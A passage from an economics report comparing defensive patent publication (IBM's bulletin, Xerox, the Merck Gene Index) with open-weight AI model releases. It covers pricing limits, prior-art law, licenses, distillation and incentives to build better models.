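High development costs can have the opposite effect. If development costs $60 million and each firm would keep only half its product's value, the follower could not break even against a committed leader, even with a perfect result. Disclosure then drives the follower out, no matter how large the spillover is.

Even an announcement with no technical content can help a rival by showing that an approach works. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) models a leader that announces a pending patent application without describing the invention. A follower working on something similar becomes more confident of success and may invest more. A follower with a very different project learns little about its own chances, and the risk of infringing the leader's patent can deter it.

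Angenendt and Ganglmair tested their model on press releases by American firms. Firms announced more patent applications in industries where their research was less similar and where firms tend to cut back when they face a stronger competitor. Both findings fit the model. But Angenendt and Ganglmair estimated how similar firms' research was from how similar their products were, and they observed when firms made announcements, which is weaker evidence than seeing rivals quit.

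### The condition for deterrence

In Gill's model, disclosure deters a follower if it raises the result the follower needs by more than it raises the result the follower has. Let *r* be the leader's result, *b* the result a follower needs when the leader is silent, and *B* the result it needs when it knows the leader is continuing. If the leader's result is better than *B*, it should disclose only if

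spillover < (*B* − *b*) / (*r* − *b*).

In the example with a spillover of one-quarter, the right-hand side is (50 − 20) / (80 − 20), or one-half, so the leader should disclose. In the example with a spillover of one-half, the right-hand side is about 0.36, so the leader should keep its result secret. If the follower already assumes that a silent leader is continuing, *b* equals *B*, the right-hand side is zero, and disclosure can't deter anyone.

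Jansen (2005), in *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm*, finds a similar condition for firms that are already selling competing products. One firm may have found a cheaper way to produce, and its rival puts the probability of this at *p*. The spillover is the share of the cost saving that the rival can copy if the firm discloses the method. The firm discloses if the spillover is below (1 − *p*)/2 and keeps the method secret if it is above one-half. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what the rival infers when the firm discloses nothing. If the rival puts the probability at 40%, the firm is sure to disclose when the spillover is below 30%. At 90%, the firm is sure to disclose only when the spillover is below 5%, because the rival already expects a strong competitor and disclosure would do little to discourage it.

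## What happened when firms published to keep technology free of patents?

In the models, a firm publishes to catch up with a rival or drive it out. The companies that published most seem to have simply wanted to keep using their own inventions.

### IBM and Xerox

IBM launched its *Technical Disclosure Bulletin* in 1958, two years after settling an antitrust case with the US government. The settlement required IBM to license its existing and future patents to anyone who asked. Competitors could still use their own patents to keep IBM out of a market, though IBM could no longer do the same to them. Publishing an invention was a cheap way to stop competitors from patenting it.

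*Defensive Disclosure under Antitrust Enforcement* (Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings, 2012) reports that IBM published 119 disclosures in 1958 and applied for 378 patents. By 1967, IBM was publishing 72% of the inventions its researchers reported. Its disclosures peaked at 4,229 in 1990, when it patented about one invention in five.

They explain this with a model in which a firm is more likely to face antitrust action if it patents a larger share of its inventions. Suppose an invention is worth $10 million to a firm that can enforce its patent and $4 million to one that can't. An antitrust case would end the firm's exclusivity and cost it another $2 million per patent. If the probability of a case equaled the share of inventions patented, the firm would do best to patent 37.5% of its inventions and publish the rest. If the risk were half as high for any given share, it would patent 75%.

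The government filed another case against IBM in 1969, and disclosures jumped the next year. Disclosures by inventors in semiconductor manufacturing, for example, rose from 54 to 201. After allowing for research intensity, Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings estimate that the share of its inventions that IBM published was 19 percentage points higher in 1969–1982 than in 1958–1968. This is a single before-and-after comparison based on 25 years of data, and the share had already tripled before the case began. IBM's internal rewards also encouraged disclosures. A researcher earned three points toward career milestones for a patent, one for a disclosure and none for a scientific article, and a disclosure took much less time than a patent.

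Xerox provides better evidence. It settled its own antitrust case in 1975 by agreeing to license its patents cheaply or for nothing, and began publishing defensively the next year, with 456 disclosures and 460 patents. *Defensive Disclosure of Patentable Inventions under Antitrust Enforcement* (2014), a later version of the IBM study, compares the technologies the settlement affected with others and finds that Xerox became less inclined to patent the affected ones.

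Other economists, including Baker and Mezzetti, have used IBM's Bulletin as evidence of racing, in their case to support a model in which a firm discloses findings while still pursuing a patent. Citations fit that idea to some extent, since IBM's own patents cite its disclosures about two years earlier, on average, than other firms' patents do. But any company that builds on its own research would produce the same pattern. Publishing didn't obviously scare competitors away, either. Most of the firms that entered the disk drive industry between 1977 and 1989 did so by 1984, while IBM was publishing heavily. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings conclude that IBM wasn't trying to slow a leader or deter a follower, and that its openness made room for new competitors.

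This policy cost IBM license fees. After it cut back the program and began to patent aggressively, its licensing revenue rose from $30 million in 1992 to $390 million in 1993 and $1.5 billion in 2000. Yet IBM did not raise its research spending when it switched. It had also expanded its research after the 1956 settlement, although the model predicts that a greater antitrust threat leads to less research. The growth of the computer market may explain that expansion, but IBM's history gives little sign that its research budget depended on exclusive rights. Xerox fared worse than IBM, quickly losing its dominance in copiers as rivals used its patents and disclosures. By 2000 it had almost stopped publishing defensively, with 21 disclosures compared with 1,028 patent applications.

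### Why other firms publish

Antitrust can't explain defensive publishing everywhere. For *Defensive Publishing*, Henkel and Pangerl (2008) interviewed patent professionals at 37 companies, mostly large German ones, and found that 26 published defensively. Among the 22 that gave figures, the share of inventions published ranged from less than 1% to 35%, with a median between 6% and 10%.

Twelve companies used specialized online publishers, which record the date of each disclosure so that it can be proved in court. Seven used peer-reviewed journals. Eleven sometimes filed national patent applications they did not plan to pursue, because the patent office would publish them. In Germany, filing cost as little as €50.

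A few firms wanted the legal protection of publishing but didn't want their disclosures to be read. Two pinned descriptions of their inventions to a notice board at the factory gate. One interviewee suggested a small Danish magazine for farmers, and another recalled a company that had published in an unsuitable journal in Kyrgyz. These practices make no sense for a firm that wants to discourage a rival, since the rival has to see the disclosure. Anonymous disclosures, which are common, also do little to show that a particular company is ahead.

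Firms most commonly published because they wanted to stop others from patenting an invention they didn't need to own, or because they weren't sure they could get a patent. Henkel and Pangerl show why the second reason matters. Suppose the freedom to use an invention is worth $1 million to a firm, and exclusive rights would add $50,000. A patent application costs $30,000, while publishing is nearly free. If the firm keeps the invention secret, there is a 20% chance that someone else will develop it independently and apply for a patent. The firm should apply for a patent if its chance of getting one is above 60%. If the chance is below 20%, it should keep the invention secret, because a rival would probably fail to get a patent too. Between 20% and 60%, it should publish.

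Henkel and Pangerl also asked 36 of the company interviewees whether a firm might publish to catch up in a patent race. Twenty-six dismissed the idea, and nobody knew of a case. The most common objection was that firms don't know how far along their competitors are. Many interviewees also thought a firm with something worth publishing would try to patent it instead.

The interviews are strong evidence that the tactic was rare among these companies, but they don't show that races are rare. Thompson and Kuhn looked for patent applications that different parties filed at nearly the same time for the same invention, and found that 10–11% of patents were in a race, though the firms may not have known it. The interviews also took place in 2005 and 2006, before the United States adopted its first-to-file rule. *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* found that companies published more where they lagged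 after the change, which suggests that racing became a more important motive, at least in the United States.

Firms publish valuable inventions as well as minor ones. At IBM, inventors with at least one very highly cited patent averaged 7.4 disclosures each, compared with 1.8 for inventors with no patents. Ganglmair and Kann (2025) used a language model to compare patents with disclosures published in the journal *Research Disclosure* from 1962 to 2022. Many disclosures appeared before anyone had filed the most similar patent. In several areas of technology, the journal had changed from an outlet for niche results into one for valuable developments.

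### The public gene databases

In its Bulletin, IBM mostly published research it had already done for its own use. In the 1990s, drug companies began to pay for research in order to publish it. Merges (2004), in *A New Dynamism in the Public Domain*, calls this a "property-preempting investment". These investments are a closer precedent for open-weight model releases than the Bulletin, because they funded a costly resource that others could use directly.

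*The commercial roots of the genomic commons* (Sturdy, 2025) describes how firms began publishing to keep technology free of patents. In 1991 Craig Venter, a biologist at the US National Institutes of Health, devised a quick way to identify genes by sequencing short fragments. The agency applied for patents on more than 2,700 fragments and on the still unknown genes they belonged to. Start-ups then did the same on a larger scale. By early 1994, Human Genome Sciences had applied for patents on 9,900 sequences, and Incyte said it had applied for patents on another 40,000.

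Drug companies needed gene sequences as a starting point for research, and feared having to negotiate with many owners before they could sell a product. SmithKline Beecham responded by buying exclusive access to Human Genome Sciences' collection for $125 million. Merck instead announced in September 1994 that it would give an initial $10 million to researchers at Washington University and elsewhere to sequence gene fragments and publish them. Merges reports that the resulting database, the Merck Gene Index, had published more than 800,000 sequences by 1998.

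Companies repeated the tactic when other firms began to patent single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), one-letter variations in DNA that can help identify disease risks. In 1997 Abbott Laboratories said it would invest up to $45 million in Genset, a French company that planned to build private SNP databases and patent the most promising entries. Ten large drug companies helped create the SNP Consortium in 1999, and its members contributed at least $45 million. The consortium aimed to publish 300,000 SNPs and ended up publishing 1.8 million. According to Sturdy, by 2005 even the most confident commercial competitors had accepted that they might as well release their own SNPs.

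The companies that paid for these databases made their money from drugs, so a free supply of genetic data lowered their costs. They weren't trailing in a race to sell gene sequences. Merges quotes Eisenberg's observation that the consortium's members were more like potential customers of the private database companies than rivals. Merck could accept that its competitors would use the data too, because someone else's patent could have hurt it more than sharing did.

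Merges sees a similar motive in IBM's support for Linux, a free operating system in which IBM invested $1 billion in 2001. IBM sold hardware, consulting and other software, all of which needed an operating system, and it didn't want to depend on Microsoft's. But Merck was trying to avoid dealing with many patent owners, while IBM was trying to weaken one dominant company. Linux also stayed under copyright, with a license that stopped anyone from making it proprietary, whereas the gene sequences became free of property rights once they were public.

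The gene databases stopped others from patenting the sequences they published first, but changes in patent policy also helped. The National Institutes of Health dropped its own applications in early 1994, before Merck announced its project. The patent office still granted Incyte a patent on gene fragments in 1998, but in 2001 it adopted stricter rules on how useful a sequence had to be. An appeals court upheld the stricter approach in 2005. Merck's research strategist, Alan Williamson, had cited the company's database when arguing against such patents, so publishing may have helped change the rules as well as creating prior art.

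A natural experiment suggests how much exclusive control of genes can reduce research and product development. Around 2000, the public Human Genome Project and the company Celera were both sequencing the human genome. The public project made its sequences free to use. Celera charged companies for commercial use of the genes it had sequenced first, until the public project sequenced them too, within about two years. Scientists and companies later did roughly 20–30% less research and product development on those genes than on comparable genes that had always been public.

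That comparison is fair only if the two groups of genes were equally promising. Celera also relied on contracts rather than patents, and Merges cites evidence that the spread of patents had not held back biomedical innovation. More importantly, the 20–30% measures research that used the sequences, not whether Celera would have sequenced fewer genes if it had expected to earn less from them. A free database can help drug researchers while giving companies less reason to build a private one.

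### Does disclosure reduce research?

A change in American law provides a more direct test of how disclosure affects other inventors. Starting with applications filed on November 29, 2000, the US patent office published most applications 18 months after filing, instead of waiting until it granted a patent. Researchers can compare inventions from just before and just after that date. Such comparisons are difficult when publication is voluntary, because firms choose what to publish and when. But applicants could still get patents under the new law, so it tests what happens when rivals learn more and provides little evidence about what happens when a firm loses its exclusive rights.

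Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, counted how often examiners rejected parts of later applications because an earlier patent already covered the idea or made it obvious. Such rejections should fall if inventors read the newly published applications and avoid repeating the work. Using three methods, the researchers found a fall of between 2.9% and 14.3%. One compared patents filed within a month of the change to early publication, and another compared American patents with European ones for the same inventions. As a check, they also looked at patents whose applicants had opted out of early publication and found no significant change.

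The fall in rejections doesn't prove that firms wasted less research because, as Lück and colleagues acknowledge, inventors may have done the same work and left the hopeless claims out of their applications. They found no drop in research spending or in the number of patents. In *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2018) found that patenting increased. They also found that similar patents came to overlap less and more distant ones to overlap more, which suggests that close competitors' research became less alike while other inventors borrowed ideas.

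The effect on the firm that has to disclose may be less favorable. *Pre-grant patent publication and cumulative innovation* (Aoki and Spiegel, 2009) models a leader that has made a research tool and a follower that wants to develop the same product. Publishing the leader's patent application lowers the follower's research costs, but the leader may still win a patent that keeps the follower's product off the market.

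Suppose the product would earn $100 million for a firm that sells it alone, or $30 million for each firm if both sell it. If the leader applies for a patent, it has a 50% chance of being able to block the follower. A firm can raise its chance of success by spending more, but each extra percentage point costs more than the last. For the same chance of success, the follower must spend 2.4 times as much as the leader if the patent office keeps applications secret until it grants them, and 1.2 times as much if the office publishes them early. The last column of the table adds a case closer to defensive publication, in which the leader's findings become public and the leader has no patent.

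| | Secret until grant | Early publication | Public, no patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance of success | 33% | 32% | 28% |
| Follower's chance of success | 5% | 11% | 22% |
| Chance that the product reaches the market | 35% | 36% | 44% |
| Leader's research spending | $16.0 million | $15.4 million | $11.9 million |
| Follower's research spending | $1.0 million | $2.1 million | $9.0 million |

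Early publication changes the leader's spending only slightly, but losing the patent as well cuts it by about a quarter. Total spending rises in both cases because the follower spends more. The leader wouldn't choose the last column, where it would expect to earn $11.9 million after costs, compared with $14.7 million if it kept its findings secret and didn't apply for a patent. But someone who wanted to buy the product might, as Merck did when it paid to make gene sequences public.

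The table covers only what happens after the leader has made its research tool. Aoki and Spiegel find that firms have less reason to develop such tools because disclosure makes them less profitable. They therefore expect early publication to lead to fewer inventions, even though each may be more likely to reach the market. Leaders with only moderately strong patent protection may also stop applying for patents and keep their findings secret.

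There is little evidence on total research spending. Aoki and Spiegel cite a study of 84 Canadian firms, which on average spent more on research after Canada introduced early publication in 1989. Canada switched to a first-to-file system in the same reform, so either change could explain the increase.

Even in theory, the leader doesn't always cut back. In the example it does because the product is worth much less to a firm whose rival also has it. Aoki and Spiegel find that the leader spends more if having the new technology benefits a firm more when its rival has it too, for instance because the firm would lose most of its existing business without the technology. Disclosure makes the follower more likely to succeed, which gives the leader more reason to spend.

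## Does releasing model weights work the way defensive publication does?

Releasing model weights resembles defensive publication only in some respects. A defensive publication works because patent offices have to take it into account. No office decides what an AI lab may charge for its model, so an open-weight release hurts the leader only if buyers switch to the free model or use it to bargain for a lower price.

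| | Defensive publication | Open-weight release | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it raise the bar for the leader? | Yes, because patent offices compare later applications with it | Yes, because buyers compare closed models with it | Mostly |
| Can the publisher undo it? | No | No, but its effect fades as closed models improve | Partly |
| Does it set the publisher back? | Yes, because the publisher also needs a bigger advance to get a patent | It costs the publisher sales but doesn't slow its research | Partly |
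| Does the leader learn from it? | Often, because the text has to explain the invention | A little from the weights, and more from a technical report | Partly |
| Does it remove the right to exclude? | Yes, for whatever it makes unpatentable | No, because the leader can keep a better model closed | No |

### The best free model limits the leader's price

Suppose a closed model is worth $10 to a buyer for some task. The best free model is worth $7 and costs $1 to run, which would leave the buyer $6 better off. The buyer will therefore pay no more than $4 for the closed model. In general, if *V* is the closed model's value to the buyer, *F* is the free model's value and *c* is the cost of running the free model, the highest price the closed lab can charge is

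*V* − *F* + *c*.

If a new release raises *F* to $9, the limit falls to $2. If the leader then improves its model to be worth $12, the limit rises to $4. A release lowers the limit only if it offers buyers a better deal than the free models they already have, just as a publication has to add something to the prior art.

In Parchomovsky's dice game, a player either clears the bar for a patent or gets nothing, but a closed lab with a small lead over open-weight models can still charge a little for that lead.

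The limit also varies by task. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that many technology companies signed, encourages organizations to save frontier models for the hardest problems and use cheaper ones for everything else. The law firm Cooley reports in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) that companies are adding open-weight models because many everyday tasks don't need a frontier model. A release can therefore eliminate most of the leader's margin on routine tasks while barely affecting its earnings on difficult ones.

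Buyers pay for more than capability, however. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies that found open-weight models cost 70–90% less to use than equally capable closed ones. Many customers evidently pay the higher price anyway. One reason may be that, as Cooley points out, the seller of a hosted model often promises to cover certain legal claims over its output, while a company that runs a free model itself may have no such protection. Xu and colleagues add that customers learn to adapt a particular model to their needs and lose some of that benefit if they switch. A free model may therefore have to be much cheaper to use than a closed one, or better, before it forces the closed model's price down.

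A release is more powerful than a publication in one respect, its timing. A free model can lower the price of a model that is already on sale, whereas a publication has to appear before the leader files for its patent.

### Published weights can't be withdrawn

In July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3 prompted a debate about restricting Chinese open-weight models, Amodei wrote in Anthropic's statement that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He was concerned about misuse because a developer can't easily monitor or restrict copies that run on other people's computers. The companies behind the Microsoft letter oppose restrictions on open weights, but they accept that developers can't control a model once they release it and that modified versions are hard to trace.

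The permanence of a release also matters commercially. The leader can hope to outlast a rival that merely cuts its prices. But a rival that releases its weights can't raise the price later, and the free model will remain available even if the rival goes out of business.

The effect of a release on the leader's price still fades as closed models improve. Suppose the free model in the first example stays worth $7 while the closed model's value rises from $10 to $14. The most the leader can charge then rises from $4 to $8. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the closed frontier about six months ahead of the best open-weight model and argues that this gap has lasted for several years. If so, developers have to keep releasing better open-weight models to hold the leader's price down, and they can stop at any time. A defensive publication also becomes less important as technology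 advances, but nobody can ever patent what it disclosed.

### What the publisher loses

A developer that releases its weights gives up some sales. The blog Interconnected notes that other companies can host the model and collect revenue the developer might have earned. The loss is smaller for a developer that has few customers or too little hardware to serve them. The developer also makes its future products harder to sell, because any model it charges for has to be better than the one it gave away.

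But the developer still has its data, staff and training methods, so its next model is no harder to build than before. In Bar's patent race, a publication helps the laggard because it leaves both firms further from a patent. A release adds no steps to the leader's research, and the AI race has no point at which one firm wins an exclusive right. The laggard gains time only if the leader responds to lower profits by investing less.

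### What rivals can learn from the weights

The weights are a working product, but to run them, users also need to know the model's architecture, meaning how its calculations fit together. Rivals can therefore see some of the developer's design choices. For example, Digital Applied (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5% of its parameters at any one time and Mixtral 8x22B uses 27.7%, a share that affects how much each model costs to run.

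The weights don't show which data the developer used, what it tried and abandoned, or how it kept the training run stable. People can still improve on a model without this information, although Astral Codex Ten suggests that they can't. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built a model on top of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. According to a post that Digital Applied quotes, about a quarter of the computing that went into the finished model came from Moonshot's training, and Cursor did the rest. Without the free weights, Cursor would have needed about a third more computing than it used.

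That saving goes mainly to companies without a good model of their own. A leading lab already has a better model to build on, so it has little use for a trailing competitor's weights.

A technical report could be more useful to the leader than the weights. Developers sometimes publish one with a model to describe how they designed and trained it. Moonshot's MuonClip technique allowed it to train a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) without a crash. A competitor couldn't easily work out that technique from the finished weights, but could apply a written description of it to a different model. The leader's researchers may therefore learn more from the report than from the weights, which may matter more to its customers.

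This separation makes releasing weights safer for the publisher than the models of strategic disclosure would imply. In Ponce's and Gill's models, the disclosure that discourages a rival also helps its research. An AI developer can release the weights to put pressure on the leader's prices, and leave out the training method to limit how much the release helps rivals' research.

### Distillation

A developer can also transfer knowledge from the leader's closed model to an open one through distillation, which doesn't require the closed model's weights. The developer sends the closed model a large number of prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

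Amodei argues in Anthropic's statement that distillation takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch, and that it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. Amodei runs a company that competes with these developers, and the extent of the practice is disputed. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, notes that some people doubt recent accusations because of their timing and because distillation may not work well enough, while others see evidence for them. If the accusations are true, Artzi writes, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp".

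An AI lab that sells access to its best model gives competitors material to learn from. This has no close equivalent in patent races, where a firm can keep its research secret until it files. To the extent that open-weight models depend on distillation, the leader is helping to create the free product that limits its own prices. If the leader slowed down, the free models would also improve more slowly, because their developers would have less to copy.

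### The leader can still keep a better model closed

An open-weight release doesn't take away anyone's right to exclude others, so the leader can still charge for any model better than the free one. The leader loses its advantage only if the free model matches its best model, which has happened on at least one coding benchmark but not on every benchmark.

Defensive publication and open-weight release differ most in what the leader can block. A patent can shut out even a firm that made the same invention independently, as Genetics Institute found when it lost the American market for its drug. But a lab that keeps its model secret can't stop anyone else from training an equally good one. A trailing AI developer can therefore catch up later and sell its own model, so it needs some reason other than staying in the market to give that model away.

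Secrecy does have one advantage over a patent, since a patent expires but a lab can keep its weights secret for as long as it likes.

### Is a release literally prior art?

AI developers can also patent their inventions, so a release might block patents as an ordinary defensive publication does. To defeat an application for lack of novelty, the release would have to enable a skilled person to make the invention without undue experimentation, according to *Detailed Discussion of AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(a) and (b)*, a chapter of the US patent office's manual for examiners.

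That requirement is hard to apply to model weights, which anyone can copy but almost nobody could recreate. The USPTO's *General Level of Operability Required to Make a Prima Facie Case* describes a similar problem with plants. In 1962, a court held that color pictures of a rose in catalogs did not put the rose in the public domain, because a breeder couldn't reproduce it from a picture. In 1992, the patent office's appeals board reached the opposite conclusion about a cotton variety, because growers could buy the seeds and grow the plant.

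Weights are more like cotton seeds than a picture of a rose. If the analogy holds, releasing them with a written description would stop someone else from patenting the same model. It wouldn't necessarily block a patent on the training method, because the weights may not reveal that method, just as a seed doesn't reveal how the breeder developed the variety. But a disclosure that isn't enabling can still count toward obviousness, so an examiner could combine what the weights do reveal with other sources.

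European law may be more favorable to the publisher. The European Patent Office's *Press Communiqué of 2 July 2025 concerning decision G 1/23 (“Solar cell”)* (2025) describes a dispute over a commercially available polymer. The office's highest board held that a product on the market can be prior art even if nobody else could analyze and reproduce it, and even if it is later withdrawn. The board reasoned that people could obtain the product itself. That reasoning seems to apply to a file that anyone can download, although the case concerned a physical material.

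Preventing patents on the weights themselves may not matter much. Meeker (2024), in *Apple Releases an Almost Open Source AI Model*, doubts that anyone could patent a trained model in the United States, because an automatic process creates it. But a person can still invent an architecture or a training technique. The technical report therefore matters more than the weights for preventing patents, since it can explain such inventions in words.

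A model might even block patents in fields unrelated to AI. Internet and Technology Law's *AI as Prior Art* argues that a company accused of infringing a patent could take a language model that was public before the patent application and give it a problem already known at the time. If the model came up with the patented invention, the company could argue that the invention had been obvious. The company would need an unaltered copy of the model, which is easy to keep if the weights are public. *AI as Prior Art* also suggests that companies could publish and archive models for this purpose.

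The main difficulty is that a model gives different answers to the same prompt. If it produces the invention nine times out of ten, the argument that the release works as a defensive publication is fairly strong. If the chance is one in 20,000, a company challenging the patent could still run the prompt a million times and almost certainly get the invention, but that would be weak evidence of what an ordinary engineer would have found. The patent owner could also argue that the company wrote the prompt with hindsight.

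### What an open license does about patents

Many developers, including OpenAI with its gpt-oss models, release their weights under the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0*, which software companies have used since 2004. Under its patent clause, each contributor gives everyone free permission to use any of the contributor's patents that the contribution necessarily infringes. Anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent loses this permission.

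This doesn't make the technology free of patents. Suppose a lab has patented a faster way to run models and releases a model that uses it. Anyone can run that model without paying for the patent. But a company that builds a separate model using the same method still needs the lab's permission, and a third party that owns another patent the released model infringes can still sue the model's users. Jeffrey Kaufman, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, explains in *How to make sense of the Apache 2 patent license* that the permission also doesn't cover the contributor's patents on features that other people add later.

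Lawyers disagree about how well software licenses fit AI models. The Linux Foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) argues that the Apache license may not clearly cover trained weights, and offers a new license that explicitly does. A specialist quoted in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* thinks the more permissive licenses are fairly easy to apply to models. Other licenses give the public less than a defensive publication would. Apple apparently kept its right to sue over patents in its 2024 release, according to Meeker. Cooley warns that some developers prohibit customers from using a model or its outputs to build a competing one.

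### Three difficult cases

Meta announced its first Llama model on February 24, 2023, and shared the code and training details, but gave the weights only to approved researchers and officials. A week later, someone leaked the weights, which made them widely available. Björkegren reports that Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down, then released Llama 2 openly in July.

The leak was as irreversible as a deliberate release, but it probably put less pressure on prices because businesses had no license to use the model. Competitors also couldn't infer anything about Meta's intentions from it. Patent law treats accidental disclosures differently too. Under the American grace period, Meta would have had a year after the leak to apply for a patent on anything patentable in the file, while the leak could have counted against other applicants immediately.

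A lab may also release an older model once it has a better closed one. Suppose its new model is worth $10 to a buyer, a rival's closed model is worth $8, and the best free model is worth $5 and costs $1 to run. If free models are the only constraint on prices, the lab can charge up to $6 and its rival up to $4. The lab then releases its old model, which is worth $7 and also costs $1 to run. Both limits fall by $2, which is a third of the lab's price and half of the rival's. The lab is closer to Anton and Yao's innovator, which discloses a method inferior to its best one, than to a laggard trying to stop the leader from winning. If an equivalent free model already existed, the release would change neither price.

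The third case is a release with a restrictive license. Moonshot AI's license for Kimi K3 lets companies use the model internally for free. But a company that sells access to models and has revenue of more than $20 million over 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Interconnected notes that almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds this threshold, and expects Moonshot to get a share of their revenue.

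Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven companies offering the model through one marketplace on the day Moonshot posted the weights. Most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The license may be the reason, although hosts may also have copied the official price at first. If the license does keep hosting prices up, it also weakens the pressure on closed labs. In the first example, a buyer who had to pay a host $2 instead of $1 to use the free model would pay up to $5 for the closed one instead of $4.

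The license also makes the release easier to undo in practice. Interconnected notes that if the US government sanctioned Moonshot, American hosts could no longer do business with it. People would still have the weights, but many customers who can't run such a large model themselves would lose access.

An unrestricted release of a strong model is therefore the kind of release closest to defensive publication, but it fits only some economic models of the practice. It fits the part of Lichtman and colleagues' analysis where publishing shrinks the leader's prize but leaves something to compete for. It doesn't fit Parchomovsky's game, where a publication can stop anyone from winning the patent, or Bar's race, where publishing gives the laggard more time. The Merck Gene Index is also an imperfect precedent, because a company couldn't sell a better version of a gene sequence that Merck had published,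 whereas a closed lab can respond to a free model by training a better one.

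## In theory, does a free model weaken or strengthen the incentive to build a better one?

A good free model limits what a leading lab can charge for the model it sells now and for the better one it might build. The lab's incentive to build depends on which price falls further. In the simplest case, both prices fall by the same amount, so the lab earns less but has just as much to gain from building the better model.

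### When the free model makes no difference

jessicata (2024), in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, guesses that open models reduce racing if they affect it at all. The argument starts with one company selling a closed model to identical customers. Let *f*(*x*) be the daily value to a customer of an AI model that cost *x* to train. If the best free model cost *x* and the company's model cost *y*, a customer will pay up to *f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*) a day for the better one. This is the same price limit as before, ignoring the cost of running the models. If the company upgrades to a model that costs *z*, it can charge *f*(*z*) − *f*(*x*). The daily upgrade gain is therefore

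[*f*(*z*) − *f*(*x*)] − [*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*)] = *f*(*z*) − *f*(*y*).

The free model's value cancels out of the gain from an upgrade because it lowers the company's earnings by the same amount with or without one. Suppose the free model is worth $4 a day to a customer, the company's current model $10 and the upgrade $15, and the company charges the difference in value between its model and the free one. Over 100 days, it would earn $600 per customer from the current model and $1,100 from the upgrade, a gain of $500. If the free model were worth $8 a day instead, the company would earn $200 or $700. Both amounts are $400 lower, but the gain is still $500.

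The answer changes if the company expects free models to pass its current one. Suppose the free model starts at $4 and improves on day 50. If it reaches $8, the company earns $400 without the upgrade and $900 with it, so the gain is still $500. If it reaches $12, nobody will pay for the company's current model after day 50, and the company earns only $300 without the upgrade and $700 with it. The gain falls to $400, so the company would drop an upgrade that cost $450 per customer.

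The date matters too. If the free model didn't reach $12 until day 75, the gain would be $450 and the company would break even. As jessicata points out, merely announcing the better free model can reduce the incentive to upgrade, because the company decides based on what it expects.

In this example, each extra dollar of value lets the company charge a dollar more, whatever the free model is worth. The company therefore has no reason to build a more modest upgrade because of the free model, and trains either the model it would have trained without it or none at all.

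Differences between customers don't necessarily change the result. Suppose the figures of $4, $10 and $15 apply only to the keenest customer, and the others value all three models proportionately less, with values spread evenly down to zero. The company would do best to charge half of what the keenest customer would pay, and half the customers would buy. It would earn an average of $1.50 a day per potential customer from the current model and $2.75 from the upgrade. If the keenest customer valued the free model at $8, the averages would be $0.50 and $1.75. The upgrade adds $1.25 in both cases.

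On these assumptions, free models deter new competitors before they deter the established lab. A company with no model of its own has no existing revenue to subtract, so its gain from training the $15 model is everything that model would earn. That gain falls from $1,100 to $700 per customer when the free model's value rises from $4 to $8, even if no other company sells a closed model.

### When the free model strengthens the incentive

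The opposite can happen if buyers won't pay the full difference in value. Suppose each customer has a budget of $8 a day. With no free model, the company already earns $8 from its current model and would earn $8 from the upgrade, so upgrading adds nothing. A free model worth $4 cuts the price of the current model to $6. The upgrade would be worth $11 more than the free model, so the company could still charge the full $8 for it. Upgrading now adds $2 a day, or $200 over 100 days.

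Before the release, the company had nothing to gain from the upgrade because it would only have replaced the company's own profit. Economists call this the replacement effect and trace it to Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Shapiro's *Competition and Innovation* (2010) quotes Arrow on the monopolist's "disincentive created by his preinvention monopoly profits". A firm that earned nothing before innovating has no such profits to lose.

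*Product Innovation Incentives* explains that the logic is simplest when an invention makes the old technology irrelevant. The inventor then earns the same profit however much competition there was before. The budget example works this way, since the upgrade earns $8 with or without the free model. In jessicata's version, the free model still holds down the upgrade's price, so the replacement effect disappears.

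Arrow compared the incentives to find a cheaper way of making an existing product, but a better AI model is closer to a new product. For new products, *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can have more reason to innovate than a firm with competitors, the opposite of Arrow's result. In its model, a monopolist that would sell both the old product and the new one has more to gain from the new product than a separate firm that would have to compete with the old one, provided that the new product is better.

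The replacement effect also depends on whether a firm can protect its current profits by delaying research. Cozzi (2007), in *The Arrow Effect under Competitive R&D*, argues that when many firms compete in research, an incumbent knows that its own research won't change how soon its product becomes obsolete, so its current profits give it no reason to hold back. If OpenAI expects Anthropic or Google to overtake its current model soon anyway, a free model that destroys the profits from it gives OpenAI little extra reason to hurry. However, Cozzi assumes perfect competition in research, and only a few labs train frontier models. If one of them waits, it could prolong the life of its current product.

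### Several closed labs

Competition between closed labs can produce a similar result without a budget limit. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) describe an escape-competition effect, in which competition reduces a firm's current profits by more than it reduces the profits the firm would earn after innovating, so the firm innovates to get away from its competitors. They expect this mainly where firms have similar technology. A firm that is behind has little profit to lose, so competition mostly reduces what it could earn by catching up, and it does less research. They call this the Schumpeterian effect.

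Suppose two labs sell equally good models, each worth $10 a day, and split the customers evenly. If they undercut each other, the price will fall toward zero, as jessicata notes. Suppose instead that they avoid a price war and charge as much as the free model allows. With a free model worth $4, each lab charges $6 to half the customers, so it earns $3 a day for each customer in the market. If one lab upgrades to the $15 model, its rival will cut its price to almost nothing to try to keep its customers. The upgraded lab can then charge $5 and sell to everyone, so it earns $2 a day more per customer in the market than it did before upgrading.

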